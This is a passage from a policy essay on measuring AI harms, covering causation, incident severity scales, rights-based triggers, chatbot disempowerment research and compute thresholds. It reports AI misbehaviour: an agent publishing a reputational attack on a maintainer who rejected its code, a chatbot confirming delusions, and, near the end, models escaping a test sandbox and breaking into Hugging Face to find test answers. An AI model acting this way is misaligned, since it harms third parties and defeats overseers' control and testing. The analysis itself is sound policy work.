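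The rival definition gives different figures for the two treatments. Of the 20% of patients who die after Treatment 1, four-fifths would have survived with Treatment 2, so Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients. Treatment 2 harms the full 20%, because every patient who dies after taking it dies of the treatment, not the disease.

Each side has a fair objection to the other's definition. Beckers and colleagues point out that if "no treatment" is the default, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. Richens and colleagues reply that the assessor chooses the default. Where guidelines require Treatment 1, the assessor can make that the default, and a doctor who withholds it then harms the 30% of patients whom it would have saved. They also object that Beckers and colleagues' definition counts too much as harm. Suppose an officer decides not to swim out to a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter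 kills the soldier. Had the officer tried, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier instead. Under that definition, the assessor may hold fixed the fact that the second sharpshooter never fired, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier, even though most people would say the officer could not have helped.

Neither definition is ready for a duty engineer to apply, because both require a causal model. For oversight, the choice of comparison probably matters more than the choice of definition, and a regulator can specify the comparison in advance. It could require a developer whose system replaces an existing service to compare results with that service. For an agent that acts without being asked, the natural comparison is with doing nothing. The case of the woman in the altered photograph requires no theory of harm, because the obvious comparison is with the original photograph.

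### What the AI system caused

The EU AI Act counts a failure as a serious incident if it leads "directly or indirectly" to one of the harms the Act lists. To help providers prepare for the reporting rules, the European Commission released draft guidance with *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) summarises the guidance as defining a direct cause as one without which the harm would not have occurred (the "but for" test). An indirect cause produces the harm as a secondary effect. For example, a system might misread a medical image and a physician might rely on it to choose the wrong treatment, or a credit-scoring system might wrongly mark someone as unreliable and a lender might refuse the loan.

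Both examples would usually pass the "but for" test as well, but they are indirect because someone else's decision comes between the system and the harm. The word "indirectly" therefore mainly prevents a developer from arguing that the doctor or the bank made the final decision. The draft also limits causation to cases where people use the system as intended or in a way the provider could reasonably foresee. Following a chatbot's mushroom recipe would seem to meet that condition, since a provider can expect people to cook from the recipes its chatbot gives them.

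The "but for" test works well when the system's output is a discrete event that an investigator can imagine away, for example by asking what the physician would have done with a correct reading. It is much harder to apply to conversations. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tried out eight criteria for escalating AI incidents on ten cases. One case was psychological harm among chatbot users, and the paper found that the "but for" question could not be answered for any single interaction. Someone who becomes delusional after months of talking to a chatbot may have been falling ill already, and may have talked to it so much for that reason. OpenAI has disclosed that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, but that figure does not show how many of them ChatGPT made worse, helped or left unchanged.

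Comparing groups gives only a partial measure of harm. Suppose that in one year doctors treat 30 people for a first psychosis among 100,000 heavy chatbot users, and 20 among 100,000 otherwise similar people who do not use chatbots. If chatbot use explains the difference, it caused at least ten cases, but it could have caused all 30 while preventing 20 others. Even if the true number is ten, nobody can tell which ten, so a family still cannot learn whether a chatbot caused their son's illness.

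This is awkward for any procedure that begins by asking whether AI caused the harm. Gomez and colleagues ask that question first, but they answer it with a level of confidence rather than a yes or no. One of their cases is an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin. Investigators had not confirmed that AI played any part, and the accused already knew some toxicology, so they excluded the case under their criteria. That was reasonable for a framework meant to decide when countries must coordinate, but a plausible link should be enough for a developer to check its own logs. A fine would need something much closer to proof.

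### From hazard to disaster

Once the harm and its cause are reasonably clear, someone has to decide how bad it is. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a set of terms for this in May 2024. They form a ladder:

| Term | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| AI hazard | An event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident | A booking agent holds a token that would let it delete live data |
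| AI incident | An event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm | The agent deletes a day's bookings and staff spend the evening re-entering them |
| Serious AI incident | An incident that leads to death or to serious harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment | A recipe puts a cook in hospital with mushroom poisoning |
| AI disaster | A serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its own capacity to cope | A faulty controller leaves a city without power for a week |

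Whether harm reaches the highest severity level depends on the victims' resources as well as the size of the damage. A power failure that a large country could manage easily might be a disaster on a small island.

A single severity rating can't record both the harm an event caused and the harm it could have caused. Security researchers took less than three minutes to get into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, where they obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. Gomez and colleagues rated the actual harm at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, but put it at 4 or 5 if an attacker had exploited the weakness. Under the OECD's definitions, the event was both an incident and a "serious hazard", meaning something that could plausibly lead to a serious incident.

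This ladder depends mainly on the word "serious", which the Commission's draft guidance partly defines. For health, its examples are life-threatening illness or injury, temporary or permanent impairment of the body, and a new or prolonged stay in hospital. Property damage is serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose. Other factors include the cost of repair, cultural value and people's livelihoods. On that reading, the loss of PocketOS's database and its backups was probably serious, if data count as property. For the environment, the criteria are how extensive and lasting the damage is, and whether it can be reversed.

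Admission to hospital is a good trigger because it is a clear-cut event that the hospital records. But a night under observation and a permanent brain injury both count as serious, so a developer with a hundred serious cases needs another way to decide which to handle first.

### Deaths, money and distress on one scale

Scales with five levels make finer distinctions. Gomez and colleagues use the harm categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of AI risks that also provides severity scales. They score each category separately and set their severity threshold at level 4 (severe harm), one below level 5 (catastrophic harm).

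The hard part is deciding what counts as a 4 in each category. Any answer implies an exchange rate between different kinds of harm. California's SB 53, for instance, sets one threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured and another at more than $1 billion in property damage. If those are meant to be equally bad, one death or serious injury is worth about $20 million. The legislators may not have had this rate in mind, but it affects which events reach the state's attention.

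People's own choices do not provide a reliable rate either. Beckers and colleagues imagine a driverless car that causes one fatal accident in a million trips at the speed limit, and half as many if it drives 20% slower. Buyers still prefer the faster car, even though the slower one would save one life in every two million trips and add only a short delay to each. One could infer that they value their lives at less than two million short delays. But they may instead treat a tiny risk as zero, in which case we can't infer from their choice how much they value their lives.

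The philosopher Alastair Norcross raised another problem with adding up all harms on one scale. One premature death seems worse than any number of moderate headaches, but if a headache counts for even a millionth of a death, a million headaches count for as much as one death. Scoring each kind of harm separately avoids this, because a scale for discomfort can stop at level 3 however many people have headaches.

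A high severity threshold can exclude harms that deserve attention. Gomez and colleagues scored both Grok's undressed pictures and the psychological harm from chatbots at level 3 in several categories but at level 4 in none, although regulators treated the harm as severe. The main harms were distress, emotional dependence and loss of dignity, which the written descriptions of the levels do not cover. The team did escalate both cases under the framework, but only after grouping the individual episodes and judging their combined severity, so their judgement seems to have compensated for the gaps in the scale.

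Severity levels are ranks, not amounts, so adding scores across categories can mislead. If each level is ten times as bad as the one below, it takes ten scores of 3 to equal one 4, but if each level is only twice as bad, it takes two. Nobody has measured this ratio, so a rule such as "three 3s make a 4" is a value judgment, even though it looks like arithmetic. The rule may be sensible, but whoever sets it should publish it and give reasons. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that harms that are easy to count, such as casualties and property damage, fit these scales better than diffuse ones, and that the choice of thresholds determines which harms institutions notice.

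### Vulnerable victims

Severity scales generally don't account for who the victim is. Gomez and colleagues propose treating vulnerability as a modifier that raises the severity level. Their examples are sexual deepfakes of children, which the law treats differently from those of adults, and a chatbot that reinforces the delusions of a user with psychosis. The chatbot's replies could do that user lasting damage, even if they would only puzzle most users.

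A severity modifier for victims' vulnerability is most justified when the outcome is still unknown. A developer that finds its chatbot encouraging delusions has to estimate the harm before any hospital reports it, and the estimate should be higher if many of the affected users are ill. The modifier also helps with harms that have no unit of measurement, such as humiliation, because the victim's age is one of the few facts an assessor can establish.

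Once the outcome is known, a modifier that raises the severity level for vulnerable people risks counting their vulnerability twice. If a frail person and a healthy one follow the same bad medical advice and only the frail one ends up in hospital, a scale based on hospital admission already ranks that case higher. Raising it another level would mean that the same injury matters more in a frail person than in a healthy one. Some people believe that about children, but it is a separate moral claim and needs its own defence.

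Vulnerability also makes causation harder to establish. A user with a history of psychosis is more likely to be seriously harmed by a chatbot's encouragement, but also more likely to have had a crisis without it. A strict "but for" test could therefore exclude the cases that a vulnerability modifier would prioritize. It would be more sensible to ask whether the system made the crisis start earlier, last longer or become more severe, which a doctor can sometimes judge.

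Measuring harm also involves finding out who is vulnerable. Some developers already predict users' ages and look for signs of mental illness, but they do not use the results when scoring incidents. Suppose an age predictor correctly flags 90% of children and wrongly flags 5% of adults, and one user in ten is a child. Of 1,000 users, it flags 90 children and 45 adults, so a third of its flags are wrong. That is accurate enough to raise the priority of an investigation, but not to establish that a particular victim was a child. Nor does it help with victims who have no account, such as a stranger in a photograph.

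A one-level modifier, limited to groups named in advance, seems about right. If any personal difficulty qualified, most victims would move up a level and the scale could no longer rank them.

### What can be measured reliably

The quantities that go into a severity score vary greatly in quality:

| Quantity | Where the data come from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths and hospital admissions | Hospitals, coroners | The record rarely mentions an AI system |
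| Repair costs and lost income | Invoices, accounts | The claimant has a reason to overstate them |
| People exposed to a failure | The developer's logs | Many of them may have come to no harm |
| Rate of a symptom among users | Surveys, developers' classifiers | Companies define the symptoms differently |
| Effect of one conversation on one person | The conversation, medical history | Nobody can observe the same person without the chatbot |
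| Distress, dependence, loss of dignity | The victim's own account | There is no agreed unit |

Better definitions would make the symptom rates easier to compare. OpenAI counts users with "risk factors" for certain illnesses, while Anthropic has counted conversations with "disempowerment potential", which roughly means they could weaken a user's own judgement. The two measures overlap, but nobody can add or compare them. More data of the same kind would not show whether a single conversation caused harm, because it would not show how the user's life would have gone without the chatbot.

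Scores that depend on judgement need to be checked for consistency. Gomez and colleagues note that different assessors might have decided some of their ten cases differently. A regulator could test for this by giving several assessors the same files and comparing their scores. If the scores often differ by a whole level, whether a case crosses a threshold between levels 3 and 4 will depend largely on which assessor scores it.

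It may be better not to measure the harm from loss of dignity. A moderator can see that a picture shows an identifiable person and makes that person appear undressed. Those facts are enough to justify removing it, without rating how humiliated the person was.

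## Judging effects on people's rights and interests

Some serious effects of AI systems involve neither physical injury nor financial loss. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) reviews, among other incidents, algorithms that flagged people receiving housing benefit as possible fraudsters, which led to needless investigations. A tenant who is cleared may have lost no money, but investigators have gone through her private life for no good reason. A system can also damage someone's reputation, manipulate its user or make the user dependent on it.

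The law rarely measures effects on people's rights and interests directly. It relies on facts that are easier to establish, much as a content moderator checks what a picture shows instead of rating the victim's humiliation. Some laws list sensitive uses of AI in advance, and others set a test to apply to each decision.

### Listing uses in advance

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, border control, and justice and democratic processes. A system's classification depends on the use its provider intends. One entry covers systems meant to "evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026). Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) describes an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they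 do not "materially influence the outcome" of a decision. The exception does not cover systems that profile people, which include nearly all credit scorers.

The duties for these uses were due to start in August 2026. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus, the EU's amending law of July 2026, moved them to 2 December 2027. Duties for AI built into regulated products, such as lifts and toys, start in August 2028. Draft guidelines on what belongs in Annex III came out on 19 May 2026, according to *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (Data Protection Report, 2026).

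The Commission must review the list every year, and it proposed no additions in its first review, in May 2026. It can add a use only if the use falls within the eight areas and poses at least as much risk as those already listed. About a fifth of the 547 respondents to its consultation asked for changes, pointing out that the list does not clearly cover tenant screening, access to telephone and energy contracts, or insurance other than life and health. The Commission decided to monitor these uses and collect evidence of actual harm.

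That evidence may be slow to arrive. The Commission relied mainly on an OECD database of 3,791 incidents, drawn mostly from news reports. Newspapers cover deepfakes of politicians, but hardly anyone reports it when a letting agent's software rejects a prospective tenant. A list that grows in response to reported incidents will therefore tend to miss such refusals.

Companion and therapy chatbots are a harder gap to fill because most of them match no listed use. The Commission notes that the Act already bans the most manipulative systems and treats chatbots that recognise emotions as high-risk. Smith (2026) objects in *The Commission reviewed its AI list* that self-help therapy chatbots have caused documented deaths in Europe and still fall outside the high-risk rules.

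### Testing each decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The law's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Such decisions are allowed if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

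EU data protection law restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score automatically is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The case concerned a woman who was refused a bank loan because of her score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced the score and that the bank had made the decision. The court reasoned that accepting this argument would leave a gap in the applicant's protection, because the bank does not know how the agency calculated the score and the agency would not have to explain it to her.

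American states are adopting tests of their own. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law applies when automated tools "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) lists the areas covered, including jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and education. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it.

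Under Colorado's rewritten AI law, companies will have to explain an adverse outcome within 30 days and risk penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* (2026). But they no longer have a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Applicants will therefore learn why a system counted against them, but the state has given up its main tool for making such systems fairer.

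California's privacy regulations, which also apply to existing systems from January 2027, use a narrower test. They cover "significant decisions" only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making.

### One refused loan

Suppose a car-finance lender runs an AI agent that updates people's credit scores and sells the scores to banks. The agent finds three late payments on one woman's record and lowers her score from 630 to 590. A bank that normally requires 600 then refuses her a €15,000 loan. Two of the late payments were made by a man with the same surname who used to live at her address.

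| Rule | What brings it into play | Does it cover this case? |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III | The provider intends the system to score people's credit | Yes, whatever happens to this applicant |
| GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | The bank draws strongly on an automated score | Yes, if a score below 600 nearly always means refusal |
| Colorado's new law | An automated output materially influences a lending decision | Yes, even if a bank officer makes the final decision |
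| California's regulations | Technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement | Not if an officer genuinely reviews the application |

California also exempts data covered by federal financial privacy law, which removes much ordinary bank lending.

Annex III is easy to apply because the provider knows the system's purpose before releasing it. From December 2027, the provider will have to manage risks, check the quality of its data and provide for human oversight. But Annex III identifies which systems need care, not whom they have treated unfairly, so it makes no distinction between this applicant and someone whose score fell from 720 to 680 but who still got her loan.

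Article 22 does distinguish between the two applicants, but applying it requires data that nobody holds in one place. The lender knows why the score fell, and the bank knows that it refused the loan. The court gave no percentage for "draws strongly", but the bank's records could provide a test. If the bank refused 96% of applicants who score 590 to 599 and 15% of those who score 600 to 609, the score would have to be deciding most of these cases, because the two groups are almost equally creditworthy. If the bank shared those figures, the lender could have a person check any change that takes someone across 600.

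Neither approach would reveal the mix-up over the surname. The woman has to find out about it and complain, because it will never show up in the bank's results. A bank discovers its bad loans when borrowers stop paying, but it doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid.

### The maintainer and the coding agent

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the charting library matplotlib, rejected a small code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The task was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. The agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written about him (Willison 2026, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*). The post accused Shambaugh by name of "gatekeeping".

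In his summary in the AI Incident Database's *Report 6870* (2026), Shambaugh describes an agent "of unknown ownership" that tried to shame him into accepting its code. CoClaw's *Scott Shambaugh and the PR Rejection That Became a Reputation Attack* reports that an accountable owner was slow to appear. Willison thought the agent was acting largely on its own. 404 Media is more cautious about such claims in *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, because people had posed as agents on the platform Moltbook.

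The list of uses doesn't help Shambaugh. In Nannini and colleagues' table of common agents, coding agents fall under the Act's transparency rules but not its high-risk rules. If the owner ran the agent as a hobby, the Act would not count the owner as a deployer.

Tests based on decisions don't fit this case much better. The agent did not decide whether Shambaugh could have a loan, a job or a home, so Colorado's law would not apply. A lawyer might argue that publishing the post was an automated decision that significantly affected him. But the remedy under Article 22 of the GDPR is to have a person reconsider the decision, and by then the post is public. Defamation law fits the facts best, but it also applies only after publication. It generally requires a false statement of fact and someone to sue, and an accusation of prejudice may count as opinion.

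The trigger should be the agent's action rather than the content of its post. A human contributor could have published the same complaint, and people should be free to criticise maintainers, who have some power over other people's work. If an agent with a coding task is about to publish text about a named person, a program can hold the text until the owner approves it. The program doesn't have to judge whether the criticism is fair, and an owner who approves the post is plainly responsible for it. Some false alarms would occur, such as release notes that thank contributors by name, but each would take the owner less than a minute.

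Ars Technica withdrew an article about the same case because it contained quotes that AI had fabricated. The publication was responsible for the article and still published it, so a rule requiring someone to approve the text would not have been enough to prevent this.

### What Sharma and colleagues counted

Shambaugh objected to what the agent did, but an effect is harder to judge when the affected person likes it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

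Under one definition, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. The example given is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could tell her that the forest is scrubland, pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife, or draft a public comment that misstates her position. Losing a skill does not count by itself, so a sailor who has GPS is not disempowered by forgetting how to navigate by the stars.

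A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly rated the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations and a stronger one rated the rest on a scale from none to severe:

| What may be distorted | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The chatbot endorses a questionable belief or gives biased information | The chatbot confirms a delusion or makes up information |
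| Value judgements | The user regularly asks it what is right or wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to it |
| Actions | The user regularly hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The severe rates for value judgements and actions were lower, though each was above 1 in 10,000. The rate of moderate or severe potential ranged from under 1% in conversations about software development to about 8% in those about relationships and lifestyle.

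These figures are rough. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but moderate and severe are only one level apart. Errors also distort a count more when the cases being counted are rare. If the model had wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, that would account for about 750 of the 1,140 severe ratings.

The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In another 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message drafted by Claude that they later regretted. The researchers give "it wasn't me" as a typical expression of this regret. Both rates are probably too low, since few people return to a chatbot to report what happened.

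In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, whether the potential concerned beliefs, value judgements or actions. Where there were signs of actual disempowerment, users who had adopted false beliefs still rated the conversations more positively than average, but users who had acted or judged against their own values rated them much less positively.

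The ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. Even so, a developer that relied on user ratings to find harmful conversations would miss many of them.

### When the user approves

Mill's principle suggests leaving such users alone. An adult asked for advice, received it and liked it. The developer then uses another AI model to review the conversation, and the model classifies her judgement as not authentically her own. People have always taken moral advice from priests, parents and horoscopes, and regulators do not assess whether they defer too much. Sharma and colleagues accept that deference is not harmful in itself.

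This objection is convincing for moral advice and scripted messages, but much less so for false beliefs. A woman who asks Claude to write a message to her boyfriend and sends it unchanged knows what she is doing. She may regret it, but people also regret messages they wrote themselves, and the study does not compare how often each happens. But Mill required that people not be deceived when they consent. Claude told some users who suspected they were being followed that everyday coincidences were "100% certain" proof. Their approval cannot excuse that answer, since they approved of it partly because they believed it.

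The severity scale reflects the same difference. For beliefs, it mostly describes what the chatbot does, while for value judgements and actions it mostly describes what the user does. Someone overseeing the system has a much stronger case for correcting the chatbot than for correcting the user.

Changing the chatbot's answers is also a mild form of interference. If Anthropic trains Claude to stop claiming certainty about things it cannot know, users remain free to believe whatever they like. Expressing doubt interferes even less than the arguing and pleading that Mill allowed. Leaving the answers to user ratings is not neutral either, because the developer would then be training the chatbot to give whichever answers people like at the time. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores answers during training, on 360 prompts written to invite disempowering replies. Choosing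 the answers it scored highest did not much change how common such replies were.

A developer can overcorrect. A chatbot that answers every request for advice by asking about the user's values is tiresome, and it imposes a particular view of how people should make decisions. Developers also need to be especially careful when they intervene to reduce dependence. Some users asked Claude whether to shower or eat first. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the user's human support had collapsed, so cutting that person off from Claude could do more harm than the dependence.

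An AI system can harm a person's interests even when the person approves, most clearly when the approval rests on something false that the system said or confirmed. A practical trigger for intervention would be a chatbot stating as certain something it has no means of knowing, such as a stranger's intentions. A reviewer can see that in the transcript without deciding what the user's true values are. For scripts and moral advice, an informed adult's approval should normally be enough reason not to intervene.

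### When other people's interests should come first

The user's approval matters less when the effect falls on someone else. In the study, the beliefs most often at risk of distortion were about what other people were thinking. Claude labelled partners "narcissistic" or "toxic" after hearing only one side, and some users ended relationships as a result. The partners were not in the conversation, so they could not correct what was said about them.

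Users may still have good reasons to affect other people. Banks have to refuse some loans, and tenants have to be able to complain about their landlords. Third parties' interests should outweigh the user's wishes when the effect on third parties is serious or hard to reverse and the user could achieve any legitimate aim without causing it.

By this standard, the bank may refuse a risky applicant, but it may not base the refusal on another man's late payments, because accurate data would protect the bank just as well. The coding agent could have argued for its code without attacking Shambaugh. A sexualised deepfake of a real person clearly fails this standard, since no legitimate aim requires one.

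Privacy cases often depend on how much the user needs to know. Suppose a user asks an agent to find out everything about a new neighbour, and it compiles her employer, her daily routine and her child's school. Each fact was already public, but the combined profile would be very useful to a stalker. The agent should decline to compile it, particularly because the neighbour will probably never know about it and so cannot complain. The agent should still check a specific fact the user needs, such as whether the neighbour is a licensed electrician.

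The partner's case is less clear. Nobody has a right to keep a relationship that the other person wants to end, and calling a violent partner abusive may be accurate and useful. A chatbot can say that the behaviour described is dangerous and help the user get to safety without diagnosing a partner it knows only from the user's account. This protects the partner from a false diagnosis and takes away almost none of the help that a user in danger needs.

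### Why rights make difficult triggers

A provider can tell from its own product description whether its system falls under a listed use. But whether the system has infringed a right usually depends on facts outside the system and on whether its action was justified. For example, the same loan refusal can be prudent or discriminatory, depending on how the lender treats other applicants.

Suppose a lender refuses 30% of applicants from one ethnic group and 24% from another. If each group has 100 applicants, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in three. With 1,000 in each group, chance is a poor explanation, but a difference in income might still account for the gap. In either case, no single file would show discrimination, so a reviewer who checks decisions one at a time could approve them all without noticing the gap.

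The lender also needs to know each applicant's ethnicity to make the comparison, but data protection law restricts the use of such data. The Digital Omnibus now lets developers and deployers use it to detect and correct bias, but only if other data would not do and they delete it afterwards, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Checking for discrimination therefore requires some intrusion on applicants' privacy. This conflict also complicates the reporting of serious incidents, which under the AI Act include breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights.

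Complaints are easier to collect but misleading. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 people in a year, 300 of them contest the decision, and a reviewer finds that 90 of the 300 refusals were wrong. The reviewer then checks a random sample of the other 9,700 and finds errors in 4% of the sample. That implies about 390 more wrong refusals, over four times as many as the complaints revealed. A regulator could therefore require lenders to review a random sample of refusals, and intervene when the error rate passes a set threshold. A named person can check that rate even if no applicant complains.

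## Thresholds based on scale

A regulator that samples lenders' refusals must first decide which lenders to check, and then how many wrong refusals justify intervention. Scale matters to both decisions. The size of a company or its AI model often determines who has to follow a rule, and the number of people affected often determines when a failure is bad enough to act on. A small company can harm many people in a year when a much larger one harms nobody, so a limit that works for one purpose may be useless for the other.

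### Size limits in current laws

Two laws set thresholds based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about twelve days to do that many. California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, including those used for fine-tuning and other later training (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*).

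SB 53 also has a revenue threshold. Any developer above the computation threshold must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists the increase among several changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns.

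Other laws base their thresholds on the number of users. The EU's Digital Services Act reserves its strictest duties for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Canada's Bill C-34, which the government introduced in June 2026, would cover social media, chatbots and some other online services above a certain number of users. Cabinet would set that number by regulation and could also designate a smaller service, as Gowling WLG's *What Bill C-34 means for online service providers in Canada* explains.

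| Law | What it measures | Limit | What applies below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Computation used to train a general-purpose model | 10²⁵ operations | The Commission can designate a model |
| SB 53 | Computation used to train a model | 10²⁶ operations | Developers may report incidents voluntarily |
| SB 53, stricter tier | Yearly revenue, including affiliates | $500 million | The lighter duties, if the model is above 10²⁶ |
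| Digital Services Act | Monthly users in the EU | 45 million | Lighter duties |
| Bill C-34 | Users of the service | Not yet set | Cabinet can designate a service |

### Cheap to check and known in advance

A threshold based on scale can be applied without settling whether a system has caused harm. Assessors can disagree for months about whether a chatbot caused a crisis, but a developer knows roughly how much computation it will buy before training starts. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends computation as an indirect but practical measure of risk, partly because it lets a regulator intervene early. AI regulators lack the long record of accidents from which aviation regulators can estimate risk. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose that developers notify the authorities when they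 commit the resources for a training run, but add that the law should specify more clearly how certain a developer must be that it will cross the threshold.

SB 53 makes these advantages explicit. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, and must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how easily they can work this out, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

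Computation is harder for outsiders to verify than revenue or user numbers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that no regime has an independent technical way to check how much computation a developer used, or whether it disclosed every relevant training run. A developer could also stay below a limit by splitting its training across reporting boundaries, or by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Revenue is easier to verify because auditors already check it. User numbers fall in between. The company counts its own users, one person may have more than one account, and someone who uses a chatbot without logging in may be counted several times or not at all.

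Bill C-34 does not yet define its numerical threshold, so operators cannot know its full scope in advance (Torys, *Bill C-34*, 2026). Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, criticises the government for leaving dozens of key issues to later regulations, and reports one MP's claim that settling them all in the bill would take 1,500 pages. That is a weak reason for omitting a single number, and a better one is that Cabinet can change a regulation much faster than Parliament can amend an Act. The bill is still before a House of Commons committee, which will consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

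### Size as a measure of danger

The best-known objection to size limits comes from Gavin Newsom, the governor of California. In September 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest and most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous, so the bill might give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

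Carey (2025) makes a similar case against the EU's limit in *Regulating Uncertainty*. A model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations could pose a systemic risk if someone built it into critical infrastructure, while a model above the limit might pose none. Developers can also improve a model's abilities without bringing it closer to the limit by using more computation when it answers questions and less when they train it.

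How much these objections matter depends on the harm. The credit score that mixed up two people with the same surname could have come from a program small enough to run on a laptop, which no computation threshold would catch. A list of sensitive uses is the right tool for such cases. But SB 1047 targeted catastrophes such as an AI-assisted biological attack, and the ability to help with those has tended to appear first in the largest general models. Size is a reasonable first filter for that purpose, even though a regulator can learn very little from it about any particular model.

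A crude limit is easier to defend when the duties it brings are light, because a false alarm then does little harm. A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which also has a computation limit. The two decisions can be reconciled because SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish and report information, so a developer whose huge model turns out to be harmless has done little more than some unnecessary paperwork.

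EU law allows corrections in both directions. The Commission can designate a model below the limit as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria include the model's autonomy, its number of end users and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A provider above the limit can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. Carey criticizes the Act for not explaining how to weigh the criteria against each other. Someone also has to notice a model below the limit before the Commission can designate it.

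The Commission's research centre has since published a study proposing that the number of people who use a model, its "reach", could be a key indicator of systemic risk, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. Reach is a better guide than computation to how many people a failure could affect, but a worse guide to how badly a single user could misuse the model. A model that helps one person make a nerve agent is dangerous even with only forty users. Reach can also be hard to measure, because a developer that lets anyone download its model may not know how many people use it.

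### Companies or models

Some of the trouble comes from regulating each model individually. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes events in July 2026 that show why it may be better to regulate the company. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off their safety filters to measure this accurately. The models found an unknown flaw in the only internal service with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI tools, because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test.

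Several models took part, including one that OpenAI had not released. The failure was largely in how the company isolated and monitored its tests, so a rule that applied only when a developer released a model would have taken effect too late. A rule that applies to companies can cover testing, security and internal use, whichever models are involved. It also avoids arguments about what counts as a separate model, which become harder to settle as developers keep retraining and combining models.

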